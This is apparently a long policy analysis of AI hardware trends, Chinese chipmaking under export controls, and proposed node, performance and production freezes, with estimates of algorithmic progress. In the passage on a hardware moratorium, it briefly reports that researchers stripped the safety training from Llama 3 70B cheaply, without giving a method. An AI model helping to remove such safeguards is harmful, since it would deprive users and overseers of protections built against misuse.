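The best length for a run, in years, is 1 ÷ ln G, where G is the combined yearly improvement in hardware and algorithms. With supercomputers improving by a factor of 2.5 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3, G is 7.5 and the best length is about six months. If hardware improvement slowed to a factor of 1.4 a year, the best length would rise to a little over eight months. Developers could therefore use longer runs to recover part of what they lost in a slowdown, but only a one-time factor of about 1.4.

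### Price-performance since 2023

The 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%) comes from Epoch AI's estimates of the number and price of AI chips sold each quarter from 2023 to 2025. The gain was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then about 100% a year as customers moved from the H100 to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Smaller transistors can explain little of that jump, since Dally's factor for manufacturing rose only from 2.5 to 3 between those two generations.

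Shorter numbers do not explain this growth either, because the measure multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. Developers who can use the shorter numbers therefore gain more than 49% a year.

Part of the increase comes from lower prices. The estimate puts the H100's price at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. After adjusting for inflation, the unchanged chip delivered 25% more performance per dollar.

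The sellers' margins are large enough to allow much larger price cuts. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. This comparison favors Google's chip because it uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners but what Nvidia charges its customers. It also uses peak speeds, which software may not reach.

Older estimates are lower than the newer 49% a year; Epoch AI previously put the gain for leading AI chips at 30%. The 49% figure covers only the accelerator, while another Epoch AI series also includes each chip's share of the server's cost. Developers have to buy the server too, so the newer figure may overstate how quickly a complete system gets cheaper.

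### The installed base

The world's AI chips had a combined capacity of more than 15 million H100s by January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown by a factor of 2.6 in a year. If the whole installed base grew at that rate, about 60% of its capacity was less than a year old.

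Counting arithmetic operations can understate what the newer chips do. Over the same year, the capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long, multi-step tasks, grew 4.6 times. Agents depend heavily on memory, so operation counts are a poor measure of how many a data centre can run.

The AI computing capacity sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive in volume.

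### What happens when spending stops rising

Nesov argues that training compute will grow much more slowly once budgets stop rising, probably around 2028 or 2029. He starts his estimate from the machines used to train three generations of models. The last row is his projection, and the costs include servers, networks and buildings.

| Year | Training system | 16-bit operations per second | Cost |
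| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | Not given |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | Projected | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |

These systems become about 160 times faster in the four years to 2026, or 3.55 times faster each year. The number of chips grows about 2.1 times a year, and the speed of each chip grows 1.7 times. Cost grows 2.35 times a year, and price-performance about 1.4 times. At the same pace, a system would cost $770 billion in 2030, which Nesov thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become far more capable and profitable by then.

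If spending then levels off, growth falls from 3.55 times a year to 1.4. Training systems would become about 2,000 times as fast between 2022 and 2028. The next factor of 2,000 would take:

ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years

That puts it at about 2050. Nesov adds that developers will have used up most of the available human-written text by around 2030. A model of the size he projects for 2028 could need 1,400 trillion tokens (pieces of words), which might mean repeating 100 trillion tokens 14 times. The second factor of 2,000 would then improve models less than the first.

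The 2,000-fold estimate for 2050 assumes that spending stops growing while hardware keeps improving. Both assumptions are doubtful. If budgets still grew 10% a year, compute would grow by a factor of 1.54 a year and reach the next 2,000-fold increase around 2045. But flat chip sales would also mean flat research budgets for better chips. If that slowed price-performance growth to a factor of 1.2 a year, the increase would take about 42 years.

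One commenter objected that falling profit margins would make chips cheaper after a slowdown. Nesov answered that avoidable margins make up at most 60% of a system's cost, so removing them would shorten the 22 years by less than three.

### Spending in 2026

So far, Nesov's spending assumptions look slightly low. The largest known AI data centre in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, had the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, while his estimate for the year was about 1.1 million. At his prices, Colossus 2 would have cost about $33 billion. Epoch AI gives a similar cost, $35 billion, for another site with 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, and the largest sites are close to a gigawatt.

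Nesov's projection for 2028 looks harder to reach. The $140 billion system he projects would equal 15 million H100s, while Epoch AI expects Meta's planned Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million by January 2028. Epoch AI also reports that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the largest site would equal about 6 million H100s by January 2028 and 15 million late that year. Developers could also train one model across several sites, so Hyperion's size does not rule out Nesov's projection.

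Money may run short first. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. New computing capacity grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and price-performance by a factor of 1.49, which implies that spending on chips grows by a factor of about 1.7. If these companies' total capital spending grew that fast and their operating cash flow grew 20% a year, their spending would be about twice their cash flow after two years. They could borrow the difference, but probably not for long.

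However, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for running AI models was growing much faster than the supply of computing. If customers pay enough for that use, cash flow could rise much faster than 20% a year and spending could keep growing past 2028. Nesov allows for this, since he expects a slowdown only if AI does not become a transformative commercial success. A plateau around the end of the decade is plausible, but the 2026 figures don't show that one has begun.

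### When better hardware matters most

If chips improved by 49% a year, they would deliver 7.3 times as much computing per dollar after five years. If that improvement stopped completely, every developer's budget would buy 7.3 times less computing at that point than it otherwise would have, whether or not the budget was growing. The resulting delay would depend heavily on spending. The table shows how long it takes to increase training compute a hundredfold if training runs stay the same length.

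| Growth in spending | Price-performance improves 49% a year | Price-performance stays constant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 times a year | 2.8 years | 3.7 years |
| 10% a year | 9.3 years | 48 years |
| None | 11.5 years | Never |

While budgets grow by a factor of 3.5 each year, halting all improvement in price-performance would delay the hundredfold increase in training compute by less than a year, and a node freeze would delay it even less. Once budgets level off, training compute can grow only through better hardware, so the same halt would stop its growth.

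A freeze that began in 2026 might therefore seem ineffective for several years and then become very restrictive, even though its rules had not changed. The companies it restricts would then have more reason to fight it. Governments could wait to impose a freeze until spending levelled off, but by then the installed base would be far larger and, on Nesov's projection, the biggest training system would already be about 14 times as fast as the one he expected for 2026.

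## China's chipmakers under export controls

China's chip industry has worked for several years without the equipment that the newest nodes require. Since 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, has refused to let ASML sell EUV scanners to China. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, tightened the rules in 2023, and in December 2024 extended them to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that most AI accelerators use.

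These controls are the nearest thing so far to a node freeze, but they leave gaps. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) points out that ASML is still allowed to ship some older scanners to China. These can make 7 nm-class chips, and probably smaller ones if someone subsidises the low output. SMIC, China's largest foundry, has reached new nodes with such scanners by exposing each layer several times. Chinese chipmakers also had more reason to hurry than they would in a worldwide freeze, because their foreign rivals kept improving.

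### SMIC's 7 nm and 5 nm-class processes

SMIC's best process in volume production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin accelerators, fits about 224 million. TSMC's 7 nm node from 2018 fits about 100 million, according to figures Scotten Jones used in 2020, so N+3 is only slightly denser. But Huawei, SMIC's most important customer for advanced chips, claims 155 million for its 2025 phone chip, which would put SMIC closer to TSMC's 5 nm node.

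N+3's node label is just as uncertain. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* describes N+3 as an enhanced 7 nm process meant to perform like 5 nm. Lee (2026) reports in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* that a teardown of an N+3 phone chip showed further progress in density but a significant gap in energy efficiency.

Yield is a bigger problem than density. About four out of five AI chips that SMIC makes for the designer Cambricon miss their targets, according to Tom's Hardware, although Cambricon may be able to sell some of these as slower products. Large chips suffer most:

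share of working chips = e^(−defects per mm² × chip area)

Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre chips would work. Huawei's 2025 accelerator, the Ascend 910C, used two pieces of silicon (dies) of about 665 square millimetres each, and the newer Ascend 950 uses two of about 400. By the same calculation, the smaller size raises the share of dies that work from 18% to 35%.

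Reliable cost figures are hard to find. A Korean news report reposted on SemiWiki forecast that SMIC's 5 nm process would have a yield of about 30% and a price 50% above TSMC's. If that price is per wafer and 60% of TSMC's chips work, a working chip from SMIC would cost three times as much as one from TSMC (1.5 × 60 ÷ 30). The forecast came from unnamed industry sources, so it is weak evidence.

Estimates of volume also differ. In February 2026 Nikkei Asia put China's output of advanced chips at less than 20,000 wafers, presumably per month, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. Patel and colleagues had estimated SMIC's advanced capacity alone at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. The fabs may be producing less than their capacity, which would explain some of the difference.

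Even 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for Huawei's accelerators. A wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. If a fifth of them work and each accelerator uses two, a wafer yields 14 accelerators. That is about 3.4 million a year, roughly three times the number of Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. But phone chips and Huawei's competitors use the same process. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes this capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design. Officials help allocate the wafers and favour Huawei, so smaller designers probably run short first.

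### Huawei's Ascend accelerators

The table compares Huawei's best 2026 accelerator with Nvidia's, using figures from Epoch AI.

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia Rubin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4-bit operations per second | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 13.5 × 10¹⁵ | About 35 × 10¹⁵ |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 4 | 8 | 22 |

On 8-bit numbers, Huawei's 950DT is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Price narrows the gap with Nvidia's newer B300. If the 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, and the B300 costs $40,000, the B300 does 3.4 times as many 4-bit operations per dollar and has the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei's less mature software probably widens the gap again. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with Huawei engineers on site to help, but had to go back to Nvidia.

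Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's accelerators would have the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million for Nvidia's. Huawei's output of computing power has grown more slowly than its number of chips because, by this measure, an Ascend 950 is only about two-thirds as powerful as a 910C. Huawei had got most of its 910C dies from TSMC, and when it turned to SMIC it had to use smaller ones.

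Memory has limited Huawei more than transistors have. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make a million accelerators in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They expected China's main memory maker, CXMT, to supply enough for 250,000 to 300,000. That part of the forecast looks about right, since Epoch AI expects 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM. But Huawei also designed a version of the 950 that apparently uses slower, more plentiful memory, and it planned to make 750,000 of them. This version suits the stage in which a model processes a user's prompt, before it starts responding, because that stage needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory traffic.

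Huawei's road map relies little on better transistors. The company promises a fourfold increase in speed per chip from the 950 to the 970, due in late 2028, but SMIC's next process should raise transistor density by only about 20%. On a logarithmic scale, the density increase would account for 13% of the speedup, the same share that Bill Dally attributed to manufacturing in Nvidia's progress from 2012 to 2023. Most of the rest would have to come from larger dies and from packaging more of them in each chip, because Huawei does not plan to stack logic dies in its accelerators until 2030.

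### CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72

Huawei also makes up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs with optical cables so they can work almost like one machine. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 does the same with 72 B200s in a single rack, linked by copper. The figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, with speeds for 16-bit numbers.

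| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Operations per second | 300 × 10¹⁵ | 180 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7 |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |
| Operations per joule | 0.54 trillion | 1.24 trillion | 0.43 |
| Memory | 49.2 terabytes | 13.8 terabytes | 3.6 |

Huawei's system is faster, but it uses 2.3 times as much energy per operation. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) puts the ratio slightly higher, at 2.5. Counting each chip's share of the networking equipment, a 910C draws about 1.5 kilowatts and a B200 about 2, but the 910C is less than a third as fast.

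The extra electricity costs little. Huawei's CloudMatrix draws 317 kilowatts more than the 242 that Nvidia's system would need to match its speed. At $56 per megawatt-hour, a price Tom's Hardware gives for some Chinese regions, the difference costs about $780,000 over five years, or $2,000 per accelerator. Patel, Nishball and Xie argue that China has plenty of power and is short only of chips, so the inefficiency does not hold it back much.

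The comparison is weak evidence about SMIC, because TSMC made most of the 910C's dies on its 7 nm node. That makes it more useful for judging a node freeze, under which good fabs would keep making chips on an old node. It suggests that staying on 7 nm, while Nvidia used a refined 5 nm process, reduced Huawei's energy efficiency by at most a factor of 2.3. Differences in design and the larger network must account for some of that factor.

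Huawei says customers have installed more than 750 of these systems (陶, 2026, *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*). Together they would match the 16-bit speed of about 230,000 H100s, or 15% of Colossus 2's capacity, and draw about 420 megawatts.

The next system, the Atlas 950, links up to 8,192 accelerators. TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026* gives its size as about 160 cabinets and its top speed as 16 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. About 1,200 of Nvidia's B300s can match that speed, and they would fit into 17 racks. Data travelling between distant parts of the Atlas shares links that may be congested, so performance depends heavily on how well the software keeps related work on neighbouring chips.

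### How far Chinese models lag

Chinese AI models are much closer to the leaders than Chinese chips are. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, mostly come from China. Estimates from 2026 put them about four months behind the best models overall. The UK AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

A rough calculation shows how small that lag is. If leading developers increase training compute fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective computing grows fifteenfold a year:

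gap in effective computing = 15^(lag in years)

A four-month lag corresponds to a 2.5-fold gap in computing power, and a seven-month lag to about a fivefold gap. Nvidia, however, produces about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. A country's total output differs from what one developer can use for one model, but Chinese developers must also be getting help from elsewhere.

Much of that help is foreign hardware. Nvidia had 66% of China's AI chip market in 2024 and Huawei had 23%, according to Nikkei Asia. A June 2026 survey of 60 Chinese technology executives found that only 30% of their accelerator spending went to local chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. Washington has also loosened some rules. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H200, although none had reached China by late February, according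 to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026).

Chinese companies also got around the controls. Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo, and received more than 2.9 million dies. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to China in the month between the announcement of the memory controls and their enforcement. Patel, Nishball and Xie report that a distributor later supplied HBM to a design company, which had it attached to cheap chips with weak solder. The packages were legal to export, and buyers in China could remove the memory.

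Chinese developers can also rent Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. The Biden administration wrote a rule to prevent this, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. And Chinese researchers can read published Western research, so they can skip many experiments.

Chinese developers have never had to depend on Chinese fabs alone, so the short lag in their models can't show that a node limit matters little. The best evidence that domestic chips are enough is GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Brookings says that it relies entirely on domestic chips and compares its coding ability with that of leading American tools, but the chips may be domestic only in design. Every Ascend 910B and 910C that investigators had examined by April 2025 contained dies from TSMC, and the memory came mainly from South Korea.

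### More computing at a higher price

The controls have made computing in China more expensive without stopping its growth. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's accelerators made in 2026 will provide about 40% more computing power than those made in 2025, even assuming that every 2025 accelerator was a 910C. More than half of the 2026 total would come from accelerators whose memory was probably also made in China. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output could grow about eightfold between 2026 and 2028, to the equivalent of a million H100s a year, but that would still be only about 1% of Nvidia's output.

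A node freeze would permit all the sources of that growth: more wafers on existing nodes, better yields, more memory and larger systems. The 3.4-fold disadvantage in speed per dollar is serious for a company competing with Nvidia's customers. But a developer whose budget grows 3.5-fold each year could make up for a one-time loss of that size in about a year.

Patel and colleagues still consider the controls effective, and they have a good case. They calculated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited memory. The Cairo Review calls the controls a failure, largely because DeepSeek and others built strong models anyway. The controls have clearly limited the supply of Chinese accelerators, but by Patel and colleagues' figures, the restriction on memory limited it more in 2026 than the ban on EUV scanners did. This suggests that a production halt could work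 by cutting off a single scarce component, whereas a node freeze would not stop memory factories from expanding.

### Does a slower frontier let others catch up?

When the leading edge moves slowly, being several years behind costs less. If density at the leading edge grows by a factor of g each year, a company that follows the same path L years later is behind by:

density gap = g^L

When transistor density doubled every two years, a company six years behind had an eighth of the leader's density. If TSMC's recent rate of 7% a year continued, a company six years behind would eventually have about two-thirds. More companies could then make chips nearly as good as the best, even though most chipmakers left the leading edge long ago.

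Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, can reportedly make 7 nm-class chips and may reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Huawei supports at least two other companies that are preparing to make advanced chips, one of them founded only in late 2023. Nikkei Asia suggests that the slowdown of Moore's law is giving China more openings.

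The controls also help fund the effort, because Chinese customers who can't use TSMC have to accept SMIC's prices. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its profit more than doubled (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Most of the unexpected demand was for supporting chips, such as power-management and controller chips, so the record doesn't show that SMIC has solved its problems at 7 nm.

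One argument that China's chipmakers aren't catching up is that the gap hasn't narrowed on the most important measures. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to have about twice the transistor density of SMIC's through 2030. Progress has slowed at both companies, and without EUV scanners SMIC will probably get no further than a 5 nm equivalent this decade. Nvidia's lead in speed per chip is growing, from about 7 times to 17.5 times as it moves from the B300 to Rubin. The lag in years is steady, and Huawei's Ascend 970 should come close to Nvidia's B200 about four years after the B200 appeared.

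China is catching up faster in memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei's Chinese suppliers can provide in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Even so, the gap in total computing power would only shrink from about 200 times to 100, because Nvidia's chips are improving so quickly. Huawei could do better than these forecasts, since it has already beaten one forecast by redesigning a chip. But so far, the slowdown in transistor scaling has not let China catch up.

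A worldwide node freeze would change this, because TSMC would have to stop while SMIC still had permitted nodes to reach. SMIC needs roughly two and a half years for its next density increase of about 20%. At that pace it would take more than nine years to match N3P, whereas TSMC got from 7 nm to 3 nm in about five. China would be unlikely to sign a treaty that kept its fabs at half the density of Taiwan's, and it might demand an end to the export controls in return. SMIC could then buy EUV scanners and advance faster, so by the time the treaty came up for renewal, negotiators might need the consent of four or five leading-edge chipmakers instead of three.

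## Three hardware freezes compared in numbers

If algorithms keep improving at their recent rate, a node freeze or a performance freeze would delay a thousandfold fall in the cost of an AI capability by four to eighteen months. The delay could be much longer if algorithms improve only because developers keep getting more chips to experiment on. A production halt mainly limits the number of chips, so slower transistor progress does little to make it unnecessary and may make it harder to enforce.

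### What two proposals would stop

In the LessWrong post *We need a hardware moratorium now*, Knaan Harpaz (2026) proposes a full halt to making and selling new AI accelerators for the data centres that train AI models. Harpaz starts from open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by a few months to a year and a half. Anyone who downloads such a model can strip out its safety training. Researchers did this to Meta's Llama 3 70B in less than an hour, for under $2.50. So however careful the leading companies are, a model with similar abilities and no safeguards is likely to appear soon after theirs. Harpaz concludes that only a shortage of chips can prevent this, because code and ideas spread freely and a fab is much harder to hide than a data centre.

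This is a production halt, but its wording leaves a large gap, because the accelerators that train models also run finished ones for customers. If companies could still buy them for that purpose, inspectors would have to check that nobody used them for training, and Knaan Harpaz doubts that anyone can verify limits on training. To work, the halt would probably have to cover all data-centre accelerators, including those for weather forecasting and medical imaging. The two proposed ways to enforce it are export controls on EUV scanners and agreements with the fabs. Export controls would not be enough, since TSMC could go on making accelerators with the scanners it already has, so enforcement would depend on the agreements.

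The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require inspectors' approval for runs above 10²². Grok 4's training run, the largest known from 2025, was about 500 times the upper limit. Chip production would continue under monitoring, although the treaty's governing council, at first the United States and China, could cap yearly output. But Article VIII would ban research into better ways of making AI chips and into faster or more efficient designs, partly because a secret data centre is easier to hide if it needs less electricity. In effect, the article combines a node freeze with a performance freeze, but restricts research instead of products. The ban might not stop the use of a manufacturing process that engineers have already finished, such as TSMC's A16.

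The treaty also bans research into better training methods, which none of the three freezes would restrict. Without that ban, its limit on training would soon become less effective. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a run at the limit of 10²⁴ operations could match Grok 4's training after ln 500 ÷ ln 3 = 5.7 years. The rule for small clusters would weaken even sooner. It lets owners keep up to 16 H100s outside inspected sites because such a cluster would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. After two and a half years of threefold annual gains, a single H100 could do what 16 can do now.

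### How long until a capability costs a thousandth as much

Suppose a capability costs $1 billion today and a group has $1 million to spend. The group has to wait for the cost to fall by a factor of 1,000:

years = ln 1,000 ÷ (ln a + ln p)

Here a is the factor by which algorithms become more efficient each year, and p is the factor by which price-performance improves each year. With a = 3 and p = 1.4, the cost falls 4.2-fold a year and the wait is 4.8 years. A performance freeze sets p to 1.

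| Case | p | Years if a = 3 | Years if a = 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recent trend | 1.4 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Node freeze | 1.12–1.28 | 5.1–5.7 | 3.4–3.6 |
| Price-performance slows by itself | 1.2 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Performance freeze | 1 | 6.3 | 3.9 |

A node freeze would stop only part of the 1.4-fold yearly improvement in hardware. Over the past decade, advances in manufacturing probably made AI chips 2.5 to 9 times as fast, which is a factor of 1.10 to 1.25 a year. Dividing 1.4 by those yearly factors gives the range in the table for the improvement that would remain. This estimate uses chip speed rather than speed per dollar, and the newest nodes hardly reduce the cost of a transistor, so the true wait under a node freeze is probably closer to 5.1 years than to 5.7.

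The natural slowdown to 1.2 would therefore delay the group about as much as a node freeze would. It would also reduce the delay that a performance freeze adds. That delay is 18 months if chips would otherwise have kept improving by a factor of 1.4 a year, and 11 months if they had already slowed to 1.2. With algorithms improving sixfold a year, the delays are seven and four months.

Even these delays hold only if nobody cuts the price of existing chips. If a manufacturer halved the price of an unchanged accelerator once during a performance freeze, the group's delay would shrink by seven or eight months.

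Most estimates of recent price-performance growth lie between 1.3 and 1.5, and across that range the first result falls only from 5.1 to 4.6 years. The rate for algorithms affects the result much more and is much less certain.

### How fast algorithms improve

In 2024, Anson Ho of Epoch AI and several co-authors estimated the threefold rate from language models published since 2012. Scher and colleagues rely on this estimate in their treaty. The total gain in the study was 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, which averages closer to 2.5-fold a year.

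A later estimate is twice as high. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, the models differ in size but share the same training method, so the differences between them show how much capability a developer gains from computation alone. The remaining improvement over time must come from better algorithms and data:

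yearly reduction in computation = e^(Δb ÷ k)

Here k is the capability gained when the logarithm of training compute rises by one, and Δb is the yearly rise in capability at constant compute. With k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, the yearly gain is about sixfold. But k varies widely between model families. The yearly gain is fourfold using Llama 2 alone and twentyfold using Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues could not explain this variation, and they put the full range at 1 to 50.

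If algorithms improved 50-fold a year, a performance freeze would delay the group by only about 0.2 years, from 1.6 years to 1.8. If algorithms did not improve at all, the group would wait more than 20 years without a freeze, and with one the cost would never fall. Both extremes seem unlikely, but the delay from a freeze depends mainly on how fast algorithms improve, which nobody has measured well.

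Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a different measure of capability, an AI system's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the system completes with a 50% success rate. They subtracted the part of horizon growth they could attribute to larger training runs and got an algorithmic gain of about 3.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval about 1.9 to 37). The estimate is close to the threefold rate, but the interval is wide enough to include most other estimates too.

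### If algorithms need growing compute

The calculations so far assume that algorithms improve at the same rate under every freeze. That may be wrong, because developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use the same scarce chips as training. If a performance freeze also reduced the yearly gain in algorithms from a factor of 3 to its square root, 1.73, the wait for a thousandfold fall in cost would double from 6.3 to 12.6 years.

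Whitfill and colleagues give a reason to expect something like this. Their model has two parts:

time horizon = F(A × C)

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, C is the compute for training and E is the compute for experiments. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much additional experiments help. As A rises, its growth slows unless E rises too. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ ÷ β times that of E. Halving the growth rate of E then halves that of A, so the yearly growth factor of each falls to its square root.

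If training and experimental compute grow together, the growth of time horizons is proportional to the growth of compute. Whitfill and colleagues applied this relationship to OpenAI's spending plans, under which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years.

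They also tested part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Time horizons rose almost linearly with training compute on logarithmic scales. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after they adjusted for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. This supports the assumption about training, but it does not test whether more experiments produce better algorithms, which is the part of the model that matters most for a freeze.

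A performance freeze alone would not halve the growth of compute while budgets were rising quickly. If spending grows by a factor of 3.5 a year and price-performance by 1.4, compute grows by a factor of 4.9. Without the gain in price-performance, compute would still grow 3.5-fold a year, which is 79% of the old rate on a logarithmic scale. Algorithmic progress would then slow from 3-fold to about 2.4-fold a year (3^0.79), and the wait would be 8.0 years, compared with 5.4 to 6.5 years under a node freeze. A wait of 12.6 years requires halving the growth of compute, so spending growth would have to slow as well.

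The main version of the model leaves out human researchers. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add them, citing an estimate that labour makes up about two-thirds of the research input at OpenAI and that its staff grows by a factor of 1.6 a year. If experimental compute had been growing fourfold a year, halving its growth would then slow algorithmic progress by only about 30%. Under a performance freeze, the group would wait about nine years instead of 12.6.

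AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts milestones such as the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates programming. One of the model's developers ran it with growth in both training and experimental compute stopped at the start of 2027. This moved the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2030 to 2039, so the remaining time grew from three years to twelve. The forecast gap between the Automated Coder and superintelligence grew from 1.33 years to well over five.

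The developer explained the result with a rough calculation. Ten times as much experimental compute multiplies research output by about 2.5, and the growth of that compute accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort. When compute stops growing, software progress continues at its old speed at first, then gradually slows toward 30% of what it would have been. Over the first twelve years, it averages about half speed, which matches the square root in the 12.6-year example. The rest of the delay comes from training runs no longer getting bigger.

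Forecasts from this model deserve considerable caution. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in it. Changing one of them, which sets how quickly successive doublings of the time horizon get harder or easier, could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That 21-year range is more than twice the nine-year delay. The delay may still be more reliable than either date, since some errors affect both runs in the same way.

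### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by training small models with particular improvements removed. The improvements they tested raised training efficiency by less than a factor of 10 in total, and they estimate that others from the literature add less than another factor of 10. That leaves a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

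Most of the gap seems to come from changes that help more as models get larger. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a better one. At the scale of 2017's leading models, the ratio would be about 77. Developers also learned to balance a model's size against the amount of training data, which saves more computation in larger models. The switch to the transformer and this balancing together make up 88% of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct at the scale of 2023.

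The price of a capability will fall to a thousandth of its original level only if someone can reproduce the capability with much less computation, and Gundlach and colleagues find the smallest gains in small computations. A 100-fold gain over eleven years is about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, a buyer would wait 9.1 years for that price without a freeze and 16.5 years under a performance freeze, so the freeze would add more than seven years instead of 18 months.

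The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Llama 3.1 405B has about 14,000 times as many. The compute needed to train a model with a dangerous capability might fall a thousandfold and still be far more than any run in the study used, so the 100-fold limit may not apply to that capability. But for small groups, the threefold rate seems more likely to be too high than too low. If it is too high, a freeze would protect against them for longer than the first table suggests. The largest developers, by contrast, would keep the benefits of scale they already have and lose mainly the further gains from still larger runs.

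### The case for progress from software alone

Opponents of a moratorium point out that many recent improvements need few chips. Developers wrap a model in a program that splits up a task, gives the model written instructions for each kind of work and tests the result. Such a program can be a few hundred lines long. Trying out different versions of the program still takes computing power, but much less than training a new model.

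Ho and colleagues give this view some support. On their scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, and they estimate that better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3 units a year with training compute held constant. They also found that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 in about April 2024. Training compute had been growing at a fairly steady rate, so compute alone does not explain the change well. A forecast made that September would still have been slightly too low for the following year, probably because of an algorithmic advance, the development of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

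None of this is strong evidence about a freeze. The figure of 0.3 units comes from a period when developers had more experimental compute every year, so it may already include the benefits of growing hardware. The method for detecting accelerations also falsely detected them in 38% of simulated histories that had no acceleration.

Some commentators expect that a task that needs a data centre today will eventually run on a single machine. Others reply that running a finished method is much easier than discovering it, and that researchers may need very large experiments to find out what current models lack. Both could be right, in which case a freeze might delay the discovery by many years but be of little use once somebody had made it.

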